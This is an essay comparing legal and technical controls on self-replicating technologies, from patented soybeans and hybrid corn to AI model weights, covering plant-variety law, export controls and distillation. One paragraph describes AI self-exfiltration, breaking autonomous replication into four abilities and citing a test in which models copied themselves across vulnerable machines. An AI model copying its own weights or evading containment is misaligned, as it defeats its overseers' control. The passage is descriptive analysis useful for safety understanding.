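# Controlling the Spread of Self-Replicating Technology, from Patented Seeds to Model Weights

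## What seeds, cuttings and model weights have in common

A self-replicating technology is a product whose ordinary use, or mere possession, lets the holder make more of it. Seed is the oldest example. A farmer who plants soybeans harvests more soybeans and can plant those in turn. Fruit growers do the same through clonal propagation, growing genetically identical plants from a cutting, a bud or a tissue sample. The weights of an AI model are also self-replicating in this sense. They are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a model acquires in training, and anyone with the file containing them can reproduce the model with modest code and suitable hardware.

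Plant breeders have tried to control such copying for more than a century, mostly because they wanted growers to pay for each planting. AI developers want payment too, but they and their governments may also worry about what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a powerful model. These aims call for different standards of success. A seed company has a healthy business if nineteen in twenty growers pay, but an effort to contain a dangerous model may have failed once a single copy escapes, because that copy can supply everyone else.

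### Why ordinary selling fails

The first copy of a new plant variety or AI model is expensive, but later copies cost very little. A breeder spends years crossing plants and testing the offspring in the field, and an AI developer may run thousands of chips for months. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that without special legal protection, an owner cannot simply sell information on the open market, because any one buyer can end the seller's monopoly by reproducing it at little or no cost. Once buyers compete with the seller, the price falls towards the cost of copying, and nobody pays for the first copy.

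*Self-Replicating Technologies and the Challenge for the Patent and Antitrust Laws* (Lim, 2013) applied the point to products that multiply in use. Every customer for such a product is a possible competitor, which could make "every first sale the patentee's last". Tractor makers don't have this problem, because owning a tractor doesn't help a customer build another.

Arrow thought an owner could keep a monopoly on information without any legal protection by keeping it secret and being the only one to use it. He considered this wasteful for society and thought it might not benefit the owner much either, since others might make better use of the information. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers and sells only the answers partly avoids the second problem. Arrow also expected legal protection to be incomplete, because using information in production reveals at least part of it,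 employees carry it to other firms, and it is hard to say where one item of information ends and a similar one begins.

His argument also implies that if another copy costs nothing to make, everyone who could benefit from it should have it. Any charge or restriction keeps some of those people out, so restricting copies has to be justified by some other good, such as paying for the next invention or preventing harm.

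People disagree about how badly free copying has hurt plant breeding. According to Lim, the private American seed trade in the nineteenth century was small and sold mainly vegetables and flowers to home gardeners. Breeders had little reason to invest, partly because they could not control what buyers did with the plants. The federal government also crowded them out by giving seed away, eventually about a billion packets a year. Because both causes were at work, we cannot tell from this period how much copying alone held breeders back.

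Written Description (2013), a patent-law blog, compared two legal scholars' views on whether innovation in self-replicating technologies depends on patents. Christopher Holman had argued in a Supreme Court brief that enforceable patents were essential to innovation in modified soybeans, because anyone who obtained "even a single seed" could replicate them. Jeremy Sheff found the historical evidence for that theory "not especially strong" for self-replicating technologies, although he preferred patents to trade secrets or contracts if society did decide to protect such inventions. Two campaign groups that Lim quotes went further and said that the patent system had not induced the "vast majority" of plant innovation. All of these views are compatible with Arrow's reasoning, which explains why a private seller will struggle to recover the cost of a copyable invention through plain sales. People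 may still invent such things, since a government or a university may pay.

### The legal term and its edges

Legal scholars call the whole class "self-replicating technologies." Lim uses the term for inventions that can multiply as people use them, including food crops, vaccines and computer code. In *A Framework for Patent Exhaustion of Self-Replicating Technologies*, Freeman Rosenzweig (2020) adds cell cultures, the engineered microbes that produce insulin and a "living" cement. In *Bowman v. Monsanto Co*, Holman (2015) adds synthetic biology, nanotechnology and space exploration. Holman also suggests that innovators may need technical limits on copying as a practical alternative to patents.

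Lawyers needed the category of self-replicating technology because of patent exhaustion, the rule that an authorised sale ends the patent owner's control over the item sold. The buyer may use or resell that item but may not make new ones. The difference between using and making is obvious for most goods, but Freeman Rosenzweig points out that it is less clear when the item reproduces, since a farmer who uses a seed in the normal way ends up with more seeds. The same is true of software, and the US government told the Supreme Court, in a brief that Lim quotes, that people often cannot use a program for its intended purpose without making another copy of it. Using an AI model also involves copying, because the computer has to copy the model's weights from storage into the memory of the chips that will run it before the model can produce any words.

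Scholars define self-replicating technology differently, and model weights are a borderline case. Freeman Rosenzweig limits the class to technologies inherently able to make more copies of themselves. She excludes a 3D-printed plastic rabbit containing DNA that encodes instructions for printing more rabbits, because the rabbit does not read the instructions and carry them out. Similarly, a weight file on a disk contains what is needed to rebuild the model, but a person or a program has to copy it. An idle weight file would therefore probably fall outside her definition, whereas Lim's includes computer code. The broader definition is more useful for anyone trying to control copies, because the problem begins as soon as a holder can make them, regardless of what does the copying.

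### Who, or what, makes the copy

People do most of the copying of crops, by saving grain to replant or cutting budwood (a shoot with buds that a grower can graft to make a new tree or vine of the same variety). In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013), a farmer who had replanted patented soybeans argued that the beans had copied themselves. The court rejected that defence but left open cases in which replication happens outside a buyer's control. Crops can replicate this way when wind or insects carry pollen into neighbouring fields, or when spilled seed comes up the following year. Biologists call the resulting movement of genes into other plant populations gene flow.

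The usual fear with model weights is exfiltration, in which a hacker or dishonest employee transfers them out of the owner's systems without authorisation. In self-exfiltration, the AI system transfers its own weights. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divide autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up a copy on other computers, and keeping it running there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a May 2026 test in which models copied themselves across a chain of deliberately vulnerable machines.

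This difference affects which controls can work. Licences, lawsuits and prices work on people who have something to lose. They don't stop pollen, which a breeder has to control through distance, timing or sterility. An AI system that copied itself would be a difficult third case, because it could plan a way around a barrier, which pollen can't do, and it would have no assets or reputation to lose in court.

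### Three harvests and half an hour

Two calculations give a sense of the speeds involved. For soybeans, the quantity that matters is how many seeds come back for each seed planted. In 2025 trials reported by the Iowa Soybean Association (2026), fields planted at 140,000 seeds per acre yielded 68.7 bushels per acre. A bushel of soybeans weighs 60 pounds, and Specht, Brhel and Conley (2023), in *Post-harvest Measurement of Soybean Seed Number and Seed Mass Contributions*, use 2,750 seeds per pound as their worked example. The harvest from one acre is therefore

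68.7 × 60 × 2,750 ≈ 11.3 million seeds,

or about 81 for every seed planted. The figure moves with the weather and the variety, because a pound can hold anything from about 1,500 large seeds to 4,000 small ones. As a check, Specht and colleagues also give an example of 131 seeds per mature plant. If 85 percent of planted seeds become plants, that comes to about 111 per seed planted, which is somewhat higher but of the same order.

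If each seed planted yields 81, one seed becomes 6,561 after the second harvest and 531,441 after the third, enough to plant nearly four acres. A farmer who starts with one acre's worth of seed would have enough for about 531,000 acres after three harvests. A fourth harvest would yield enough for 43 million acres, more than half of the 77 million that Lim gives for the whole American soybean crop. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the farmer saves every bean, that every bean is fit to plant, and that land is available. The third planting alone would take 6,561 acres. With one crop a year, as in Iowa, three harvests take three years.

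Farmers are tempted to replant harvested soybeans because seed is much more expensive than grain. The University of Illinois Extension's *Soybean Seeding Rate in Illinois* (2026) uses a price of $90 for a unit of 140,000 seeds, which plants about an acre, and $11 for a bushel of harvested beans. At 165,000 seeds to the bushel, a farmer who keeps 140,000 of his own beans gives up about $9.30 in grain sales. Cleaning and storage add to his costs, and part of the $90 pays for seed treatment and quality control. Still, the seller can collect most of the roughly $80 difference only if something stops the farmer from replanting.

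For weights, take Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized model with 122 billion parameters (another word for weights). NVIDIA's *qwen3.5-122b-a10b* (2026) gives its release date as 24 February 2026 and its licence as Apache 2.0, which permits copying. It is an open-weight model, in other words, one whose weights anyone may download, and so its size is public. At the common precision of 2 bytes per parameter:

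122 billion × 2 bytes = 244 gigabytes = 1,952 gigabits.

A 1-gigabit-per-second link can transfer a 244-gigabyte file in 1,952 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Real connections are somewhat slower because of overhead and other traffic. A 10-gigabit link would take just over three minutes. If everyone with a copy sent it to one new person in each round at the 1-gigabit speed, one copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds, or about five and a half hours.

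A thief could also shorten the transfer by sending a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. The smallest versions in Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-GGUF* are about 34 to 47 gigabytes and would take roughly five to six minutes to send over the same link. Compression therefore weakens the protection of an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time.

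### Where the likeness ends

Kiwifruit stands in the table below for crops that growers multiply by cutting and grafting.

| | Soybean seed | Kiwifruit cutting | Weight file, 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | About 0.06 cents bought; roughly a tenth of that in lost grain sales if saved | Mostly the labour of cutting and grafting | Disk space and network traffic |
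| Time | One season, for about 81 copies | Minutes to graft, then some years before the vine crops | About 33 minutes at 1 gigabit per second |
| Fidelity | Breeds true | Same genes as the parent, apart from rare mutations | Exact to the last bit; compressed versions are approximate |
| What a copy needs to be useful | Land and a growing season | Rootstock, a trellis, a pollen source and years of land | Data-centre chips and power |
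| Visibility in use | The field is in the open; the variety is hard to tell by eye | An orchard stays put for decades, and its fruit has to reach a market | Little to see unless the holder offers the model to others |

Fidelity varies more among plants than the table shows. Soybeans pollinate themselves, so their offspring match the parent. Companies make hybrid seed by crossing two true-breeding parent lines. The offspring of hybrid plants vary and usually yield less, so the farmer has a reason to buy new seed. A weight file can be copied any number of times without changing, and it lasts as long as someone maintains the disk, whereas soybean seed in ordinary storage loses its ability to germinate within a few years.

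Copied weights are also easier to hide than copied plants. An unlicensed orchard is large, and an inspector can visit it and take samples. A copied model can run in a private building on machines that look like any others. Outsiders can study the model's answers for signs of copying if the holder sells access to it, but not if the holder keeps it for private use.

Model weights are harder to use than seeds mainly because of the hardware they require. Although Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses only 10 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it processes, the full set normally has to be held in fast memory. *Qwen/Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, specifies four of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips or eight of the older H100s at full precision. These chips are expensive and few firms make them, whereas stolen soybeans need only a field. But the same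 guide puts a version compressed to 4 bits per weight on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so anyone who will accept a slightly worse copy of a model this size needs much less hardware. The chips are also needed only to run the model, so a thief can copy the weights now and wait for the hardware. By contrast, a plant has to grow before it yields the next generation, and each generation takes up land in plain view.

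## Choosing a legal right over copies

Anyone who wants to control copies of a plant or a model first has to choose a legal right, because each right covers some acts of copying but not others. A plant breeder's choice depends largely on how the plant reproduces. Apple growers multiply a variety by grafting, while wheat farmers can save some grain to replant. Farmers cannot usefully multiply hybrid corn. American lawmakers and courts dealt with these cases one at a time over about seventy years, so breeders in the United States can now choose from several overlapping rights. The table also includes the breeder's right, an international right over propagating a registered plant variety.

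| Right | Plants it suits | What the owner can forbid | What others may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant patent (US, 1930) | Fruit trees, vines, roses and others grown from cuttings or grafts | Cloning the plant; selling or importing the clones and their parts | Sow its seed |
| Breeder's right (1991 version) | Any variety that is new, distinct, uniform and stable | Propagating, selling, importing or exporting planting material | Breed from it; replant their own harvest where national law allows |
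| Variety certificate (US, 1970) | Mainly crops grown from seed | Multiplying and selling the variety as seed | Replant their own harvest; breed from it |
| Utility patent (US, for plants since 1985) | Any plant that passes the ordinary tests for an invention | Making, using or selling it, which includes replanting | Very little without a licence |
| Trade secret | Hybrids, whose parent lines stay with the company | Stealing the parent lines | Arrive at the same plant independently |

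### Cuttings first, then seed

The Plant Patent Act of 1930 covered only plants that people clone. Its rules, now in the U.S. Code's *Plant Patents* (2011), cover anyone who has bred or discovered a distinct new variety and reproduced it asexually. USPTO's *Introduction* (2024), from the US patent office's manual for examiners, lists rooting cuttings, layering, budding and grafting as examples of asexual reproduction. The Act excludes tubers, such as potatoes, and plants found growing wild. The owner can stop others from cloning the plant but not from sowing its seed. This limit matters little to an apple breeder, because apple seedlings differ from their parent and commercial growers would not want an orchard of them.

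The Act also did not clearly cover plant parts. Congress found in 1998 that this gap let traders sell parts of illegally cloned plants and deprived breeders of royalties, so it gave owners the power to block the sale and import of parts. A similar gap could arise with AI if someone copied a model and sold its answers without passing on the weights.

Breeders of seed crops waited longer for legal protection. The *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants*, adopted in 1961, founded the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, known by its French initials, UPOV. Under the convention, other people needed the breeder's permission to sell planting material of a protected variety or to produce it "for purposes of commercial marketing". A farmer who replanted his own harvest needed no permission, because he was not producing seed for the market.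 A rival breeder could also use the variety to breed a different one without permission.

The much stricter revised text, UPOV's *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants* (1991), requires the breeder's permission for any reproduction of planting material, even if the grower doesn't intend to sell it. Farmers may save seed only if their government allows it, "within reasonable limits" and with safeguards for the breeder. A breeder who had no reasonable chance to act against unauthorised planting can assert rights over the harvest instead. The minimum term of protection rose from 15 to 20 years, and from 18 to 25 for trees and vines.

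The drafters also dealt with exhaustion, the question that later reached the US Supreme Court in *Bowman*. An authorised sale ends the breeder's right over the material sold, but the buyer still may not propagate the variety further. The buyer also may not export living material to a country that does not protect that kind of plant, unless it is for final consumption. The export restriction matters because a breeder's right applies only in the country that granted it.

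The United States was more lenient in its Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970, which offered certificates for varieties grown from seed. The U.S. Code gives farmers a "right to save seed" and also lets them sell their harvest for food or feed (FindLaw, *Right to save seed; crop exemption*). If a buyer plants the harvest instead, the law treats him as having had notice that he was infringing. Breeders may use a certified variety in their own work (OpenJurist, *Research exemption*).

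The right to save seed removed much of the certificate's value. *Flowers of Invention*, by the MIT economist Moscona (2026), reports that farmers planted more than 90 percent of American wheat land with saved seed in 1982. For corn, where hybrids dominated, the figure was 5 percent.

### Ordinary patents and trade secrets

The ordinary patent for inventions, which Americans call a utility patent, has no exemption for saved seed. Until 1980, most people assumed that it did not cover living things. That year, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that an engineered bacterium that broke down crude oil was patentable because it was a product of human ingenuity, not a natural phenomenon. Congress had passed special plant laws in 1930 and 1970, but the majority was not persuaded that this showed an intent to exclude living things from utility patents.

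The patent office's appeals board applied this reasoning to plants in *Ex parte Hibberd* (1985). The Congressional Research Service's *Plants, Patents, and Seed Innovation in the Agricultural Industry* explains that some doubt remained about whether breeders could use ordinary (utility) patents when Congress had written separate laws for plants. The Supreme Court settled the question in *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred* (2001). Fed Circuit Blog's *J.E.M. Ag Supply, Inc. v. Pioneer Hi-Bred International, Inc* quotes the holding that "utility patents may be issued for plants." Soybean breeders could now prevent replanting, which they could not do under the 1970 Act.

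Corn breeders had less need of any of this, because hybrids don't breed true. Moscona gives a simplified calculation of why a farmer can't reproduce a hybrid by replanting its seed. Suppose the hybrid has two different versions of a gene at each of 26 places in its genome. Each of its offspring has a one-in-two chance of matching it at any one place, so the chance of a match at all 26 is

0.5²⁶ ≈ 0.000000015,

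or about one in 67 million. A seed company can therefore sell as much hybrid seed as it likes and still keep the parent lines as a trade secret. A soybean breeder can't do the same, because every bean he sells contains all that a farmer needs to grow more.

### Varieties that differ by one small change

Letting rivals breed freely from protected varieties created another problem. Under the 1961 convention, someone could take a protected rose, find a branch on which a mutation had changed the colour of the flowers, and sell the mutant without paying the original breeder. The mutant was a distinct variety, even though the original breeder had done almost all the breeding work.

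The 1991 revision introduced the essentially derived variety to deal with such cases. A variety falls into this class if it meets three conditions:

1. It is predominantly derived from an initial variety, directly or through intermediate varieties, and keeps the essential characteristics that the initial variety's genes produce.
2. It is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety.
3. Apart from the differences that the act of derivation caused, it matches the initial variety in those essential characteristics.

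The second breeder can register the new variety in his own name, but he needs the first breeder's permission to sell it. Suppose Anna owns variety A, Ben derives B from it, and Carla derives C from B. Carla needs Anna's permission to sell C but not Ben's, because a derived variety can't count as an initial one. However long the chain of small improvements, each breeder needs permission only from the owner of the initial variety. When Anna's protection expires, Carla needs nobody's permission. The U.S. Code extends the 1970 Act's protection to essentially derived varieties, with the same limit.

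UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023) treat a new variety as "predominantly derived" from an old one only if it keeps almost the whole genome of the old one. Varieties with a single parent, such as mutants and gene-edited plants, automatically count as predominantly derived. The law firm Cooley's note *UPOV Releases Explanatory Notes Further Defining Protection for Essentially Derived Varieties* (2024) identifies this as a point on which UPOV expanded or contradicted its earlier guidance. Varieties with two or more parents are harder to judge. A breeder can repeatedly cross the offspring back to one parent until little of the other remains, and UPOV suggests that each crop might have its own threshold of genetic similarity. But similarity alone doesn't prove derivation, because breeders who start from the same stock and want the same traits can independently produce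 near-identical plants.

The first breeder has to raise the claim. If he has good evidence of derivation or matching characteristics, the second breeder may have to produce his breeding records to rebut it. Few have tried. AIPH's *Explanatory Notes (EXN) on Essentially Derived Varieties (EDV)*, from an international growers' association, reports that national courts had decided only a few cases, and so inconsistently that bringing one was too risky. UPOV's notes may help, but they don't bind any court.

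### What patents did for breeding and for farmers

Moscona's study is the best available test of whether a stronger right over copies leads to more inventions. Patents became available for all crops at once in 1985, but they mattered less for crops that breeders could already sell as hybrids. Whether breeders can do this depends largely on the crop's flowers. Wheat, barley, beans and carrots have "perfect" flowers, with male and female parts together, which makes controlled crossing on a commercial scale very expensive or impossible. Corn, squash, cucumbers and spinach have separate male and female flowers and are much easier to cross. Moscona treated the crops with perfect flowers as exposed to the new right and compared them with the others.

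He counted the new varieties of 113 crops released from 1975 to 1995, using a government list that he obtained through a freedom-of-information request. His basic model was

expected new varieties = exp(crop effect + year effect + β × perfect × after),

where "perfect" is 1 for crops with perfect flowers and "after" is 1 from 1985 onwards. The crop effects absorb lasting differences between crops, and the year effects absorb whatever happened to all crops in a given year. That leaves β to measure how the exposed crops changed relative to the others.

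Releases of new varieties in the exposed crops rose by 119 percent relative to the comparison crops. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1985. Breeders had released far more varieties of the easily hybridised crops, but that lead had gone by the early 1990s. The effect came entirely from crops that farmers replant every year or two. Moscona found no clear change among longer-lived plants, as one would expect if patents worked by preventing replanting.

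He also used share prices to compare the rights. Seed companies' shares rose in the days after they received a utility patent, and rose more if the patent covered a crop with perfect flowers. A certificate under the 1970 Act had no detectable effect. Investors seem to have put little value on a right that let farmers save seed.

Farmers got better crops but paid more for seed. Yields of the exposed crops rose by about 11 percent relative to other crops. Seed spending in a county suited only to exposed crops rose about 10 percent relative to a county suited to none. Moscona estimates that patents nonetheless added 7.5 percent, or roughly $80 billion, to the value of American farmland in 2002, which suggests that land buyers expected the benefits to exceed the extra cost. Farm profits also rose, although his estimate (a coefficient of 0.29 on a transformed scale) does not convert into a simple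 percentage. The gain came mainly from the quarter of counties with the largest farms, and in the other counties he could not distinguish it from zero.

These results are much stronger than the historical evidence that Jeremy Sheff had found unconvincing, and they support Christopher Holman's view that patents encouraged innovation in seeds. But the method compares one group of crops with another, so it can't show for certain how many varieties breeders would have produced without patents. The $80 billion figure also assumes that patents had no effect in counties suited only to the comparison crops. Higher land values benefit landowners but don't help tenants who pay more for seed.

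Corn may be a better comparison for AI than wheat. A company that keeps its weights on its own computers and sells access already has something like the corn breeder's natural protection. Moscona's results give little reason to think that a new legal right over weights would lead such a company to build many more models. The right would matter more to a developer who wanted to distribute the weights and still get paid.

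### Which rights cover model weights

Copyright protects most software but may not protect model weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* distinguishes the short program that runs a model, which is ordinary software, from the much larger file of weights. There are three objections to copyright in the weights: they are numbers, not program text; no person chooses each number; and each number has a technical function that leaves no room for creative choice. The first two have plausible answers, since compiled software also consists of numbers and engineers direct the training in a general way. The third is harder to overcome, because European courts deny copyright to expression dictated by technical function. Copyright in the program does little to help the owner, because someone else can write another program that runs the same weights.

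Copyright may not protect model weights under American law either. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, places weights among the systems and methods that US copyright deliberately excludes. This exclusion goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, in which the Supreme Court held that an author's copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not let him control the use of the system. Courts have since applied the principle to software, for example by refusing to protect a spreadsheet's menu commands.

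Another candidate is the European Union's special right for makers of databases. It protects a collection of independent items that users can access individually, provided that the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting them. According to Wolters Kluwer's article, weights could qualify because the EU's Court of Justice has read "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map. But the same court doesn't count money spent on creating the contents, only money spent on collecting contents that already exist. The article's answer is that training gathers and organises information already present in the training data. This seems strained, because the numbers in the file did not exist before training, even though the data did, and a user can learn almost nothing from a single weight without the others.

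If the argument succeeded, the right would last 15 years, and a substantial new investment in retraining could start a new term. The right could also cover a model someone else made by fine-tuning the original (training it a little further for a particular purpose), as long as a substantial part of the original remained. But only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so it would not protect most leading American and Chinese developers.

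Trade secrecy fits weights better, provided that they stay secret. *Shadow Derivatives* explains that the information must have economic value because others don't know it, and that its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A closed model can satisfy both tests. The right gives no protection against a competitor who trains a similar model independently, and it ends with publication, since a file that anyone may download is no longer secret. If a thief posted the weights online, the owner could still sue the thief, but would probably have a much weaker case against people who later downloaded them innocently. A corn breeder who loses control of the parent lines has the same problem, though the copies take growing seasons to spread.

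Patents don't depend on secrecy. A developer may be able to patent a new method of training or running models, and the patent could apply even to a competitor who had never seen the developer's weights. But it would not cover the weights themselves, so someone who copied them and ran them by another method might not infringe it. *Shadow Derivatives* argues that patents are poorly suited to what a model learns, because that learning accumulates gradually and is hard to describe as a single invention. A patent applicant also has to disclose the method to competitors. Many developers therefore rely on contracts, which bind only the people who agree to them.

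No existing right over weights closely resembles the rule on essentially derived varieties, but that rule would suit fine-tuned models quite well. A fine-tuned model has one parent, keeps most of what the parent learned, and differs from it because of the extra training. Under such a rule, the original developer could claim payment for the fine-tuned model without owning every later improvement. The rule would probably not cover distillation, in which a developer trains a separate model on another model's answers, because the new model need not contain any of the original's weights.

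### Export controls and free speech

All these rights rely on the owner to enforce them, so they are little use to a government worried about a dangerous model whose owner is happy to share it, or about a foreign state that ignores American lawsuits. Governments have an older tool for such cases, the export licence.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its first export control on model weights, under the classification number ECCN 4E091. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 38 percent of the threshold. The control did not apply to any model whose weights were already public. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, and models made by giving published weights a modest amount of further training.

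The exemptions meant that a company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. The department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time, and it saw no point in guarding a closed model when an adversary could download a better one. But under the second exemption, each stronger open release would free more closed models from control.

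On 13 May 2025 the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Companies had until 15 May to comply, so the licence requirement for weights never came into operation, and nobody learned whether licensing could keep weights in the country. The announcement included no new control on weights. The accompanying guidance concerned chips, which have remained the focus of US export policy. Controlling chips doesn't stop anyone from copying a model, but it can limit how many copies they can run.

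A future control that did cover publication would face a challenge under the US First Amendment, which protects speech and which several courts have held can protect computer code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) responds to a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional. The comment relied on cases about source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

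The best-known case was brought by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that encryption source code was protected speech.

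Rozenshtein thinks weights are different because people don't communicate by reading them. Even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at billions of numbers, whose main use is to make a computer do something. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's analogy: handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who publishes weights as a protest against regulation.

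Rozenshtein's argument is persuasive for people who download weights only to run them. It is weaker for researchers who exchange weights to study how models work. They can't read the numbers unaided, but they can analyse them with software, and for them the file is closer to scientific data. Rozenshtein rejects the comparison with data because most people use weights as instructions for a machine, but a court might give more attention to the minority who study them.

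A court could uphold a restriction on weights even if it found that they are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government could defend a restriction on dangerous weights the same way, but it would have to show that the restriction went no further than necessary.

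## Selling the use while keeping the means of copying

An owner can make copying harder without going to court by withholding what a copier needs. Since the 1930s, seed companies have sold hybrid corn while keeping its parent lines, and AI developers similarly sell a model's answers while keeping its weights. Both arrangements work well against ordinary customers, but rivals have found ways around them.

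### Why replanted hybrid corn disappoints

A corn plant carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent. To make an inbred line, a breeder fertilises a plant with its own pollen and repeats this for several generations. In each generation, about half of the gene pairs whose copies still differ become matching pairs. After six generations, only about 1 in 64 of the pairs that originally differed still do, so the line breeds true. Inbred plants are small and weak, partly because harmful versions of genes no longer have a working copy to compensate for them.

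When the breeder crosses two unrelated inbred lines, every offspring gets one copy of each gene from each line. The offspring are therefore almost identical, and they have two different versions of a gene wherever the lines differ. These first-generation, or F1, hybrids are much more vigorous than either parent.

A farmer who replants the harvest grows the second generation, the F2. Suppose that one parent line carried version A of a gene and the other carried version a. Every F1 plant is then Aa and passes on either version with equal probability, so the F2 plants come out as

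¼ AA + ½ Aa + ¼ aa.

Half the gene pairs that were mixed in the F1 hybrid match again in the next generation. Wind pollination between corn plants doesn't prevent this, because every plant in the hybrid field has the same genes. If the farmer keeps replanting seed from a large field, the share of mixed pairs falls no further and stays at about half its level in the hybrid.

If yield rises in step with the share of mixed pairs, the F2 falls halfway back to the inbred parents:

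F2 yield = F1 yield − ½ × (F1 yield − inbred yield).

Farm Progress' *What has spurred rocketing corn yields?* puts the advantage of 1930s hybrids at 7 to 10 percent over open-pollinated corn, the older kind, whose plants cross freely and whose seed farmers could save. Suppose for illustration that open-pollinated corn yields 100, a good hybrid 110, and the hybrid's inbred parent lines 40. A crop grown from the hybrid's saved seed loses half the difference between 110 and 40, so it yields 75. That is about a third less than the hybrid crop, and also less than the harvest of a neighbour who never bought a hybrid.

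Companies in the 1930s mostly sold hybrids with four inbred grandparents, because inbred plants produced too little seed to sell directly. Replanting one of these hybrids loses only a quarter of the difference in yield between the hybrid and its inbred lines. In this example, that gives 92.5, which is still less than open-pollinated corn. A replanted hybrid would have matched open-pollinated corn only if its inbred lines yielded 90 in the two-parent case or 70 in the four-parent case, and inbred corn generally yielded much less than that.

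### Why farmers agreed to buy every year

Hybrids covered about 0.1 percent of American corn land in 1933 and 96 percent in 1960. Adoption was faster in Iowa, where hybrids covered about 6 percent of corn land in 1935, half in 1938 and all of it by 1942, according to *Corn Yield Gains Due to Genetic and Management Improvements* by Pioneer, the seed company that led the market. Farmers there switched even though hybrid seed was expensive, they were not used to buying seed every year, and they could have kept saving open-pollinated seed for free.

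The economist Zvi Griliches argued that farmers switched to hybrid corn because it was more profitable. In his account, as Meyers and Rhode describe it, hybrids had a fixed productivity advantage over the older corn. The economic historian Richard Sutch disagrees, arguing in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* that hybrids had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936. He attributes the early sales to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded Pioneer and kept a financial interest in it while in office. He argues that later buyers switched because hybrids better survived the droughts of the mid-1930s.

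Sutch's objection concerns the first few years. A government campaign might persuade a farmer to try an expensive seed, but it doesn't explain well why he kept buying it every spring for the next twenty years, after he had seen his own harvests and his neighbours'. Farmers seem to have accepted the limit on copying because it came with a better crop, whatever first made them switch. A seed company that had made ordinary corn impossible to replant, without improving it, would have found it much harder to sell.

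### Access through an interface

An AI developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a question over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answer. The customer pays by the amount of text and never receives a copy of the weights.

An API gives the customer less to copy from than hybrid seed does. Hybrid seed contains the genes of the parent lines, mixed in a form that is hard to separate, while a model's answer contains none of its weights. Unlike a seed company, which loses its connection to the customer at the sale, the developer can also read what customers ask, limit how much they use and close their accounts. The developer sees less when it sells through a cloud company. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS,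 points out that Amazon's cloud business promises not to share its users' questions and answers with the companies whose models it offers.

Customers accept the arrangement for much the same reason corn farmers do. Someone who wants to own a copy can download an open-weight model, so a developer who keeps the weights has to offer something better or save customers the expense of running a model themselves.

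### Breeding from what a competitor sells

A rival seed company would have to steal a hybrid's parent lines to reproduce it exactly, but it can profit from the hybrid without them. It can buy a bag of the seed, self-pollinate the plants for six or seven generations and keep the best resulting lines. These will almost never match either original parent, but they carry many of the same useful genes in new combinations, and the rival can cross them to make its own hybrids. A patent or a contract may forbid this, and the rule on essentially derived varieties covers some near-copies.

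AI developers can do something comparable by distillation. A developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, collects the answers, and trains another model, the student, to give similar ones. The training adjusts the student's weights so that each word of the teacher's answer becomes more likely to follow the words before it. The student can differ from the teacher in size and internal design, and its weights end up quite unlike the teacher's. It learns some of the teacher's behaviour, mainly on the kinds of question the developer asked.

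Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and distillers particularly want this text because worked solutions teach a student model more than bare results do. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives figures from a test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A student trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

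According to CNAS, a distiller can also use the teacher to write new training problems, remove errors from existing data, or grade the student's own attempts. With grading, the student does not need to imitate the teacher's answers, because the teacher only judges which attempts succeeded.

On distillation, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Using those outputs well is a research problem in itself. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards, since a distiller who wants a skill has little reason to collect refusals. That loss would matter most to anyone whose aim is containment.

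### How much have distillers taken?

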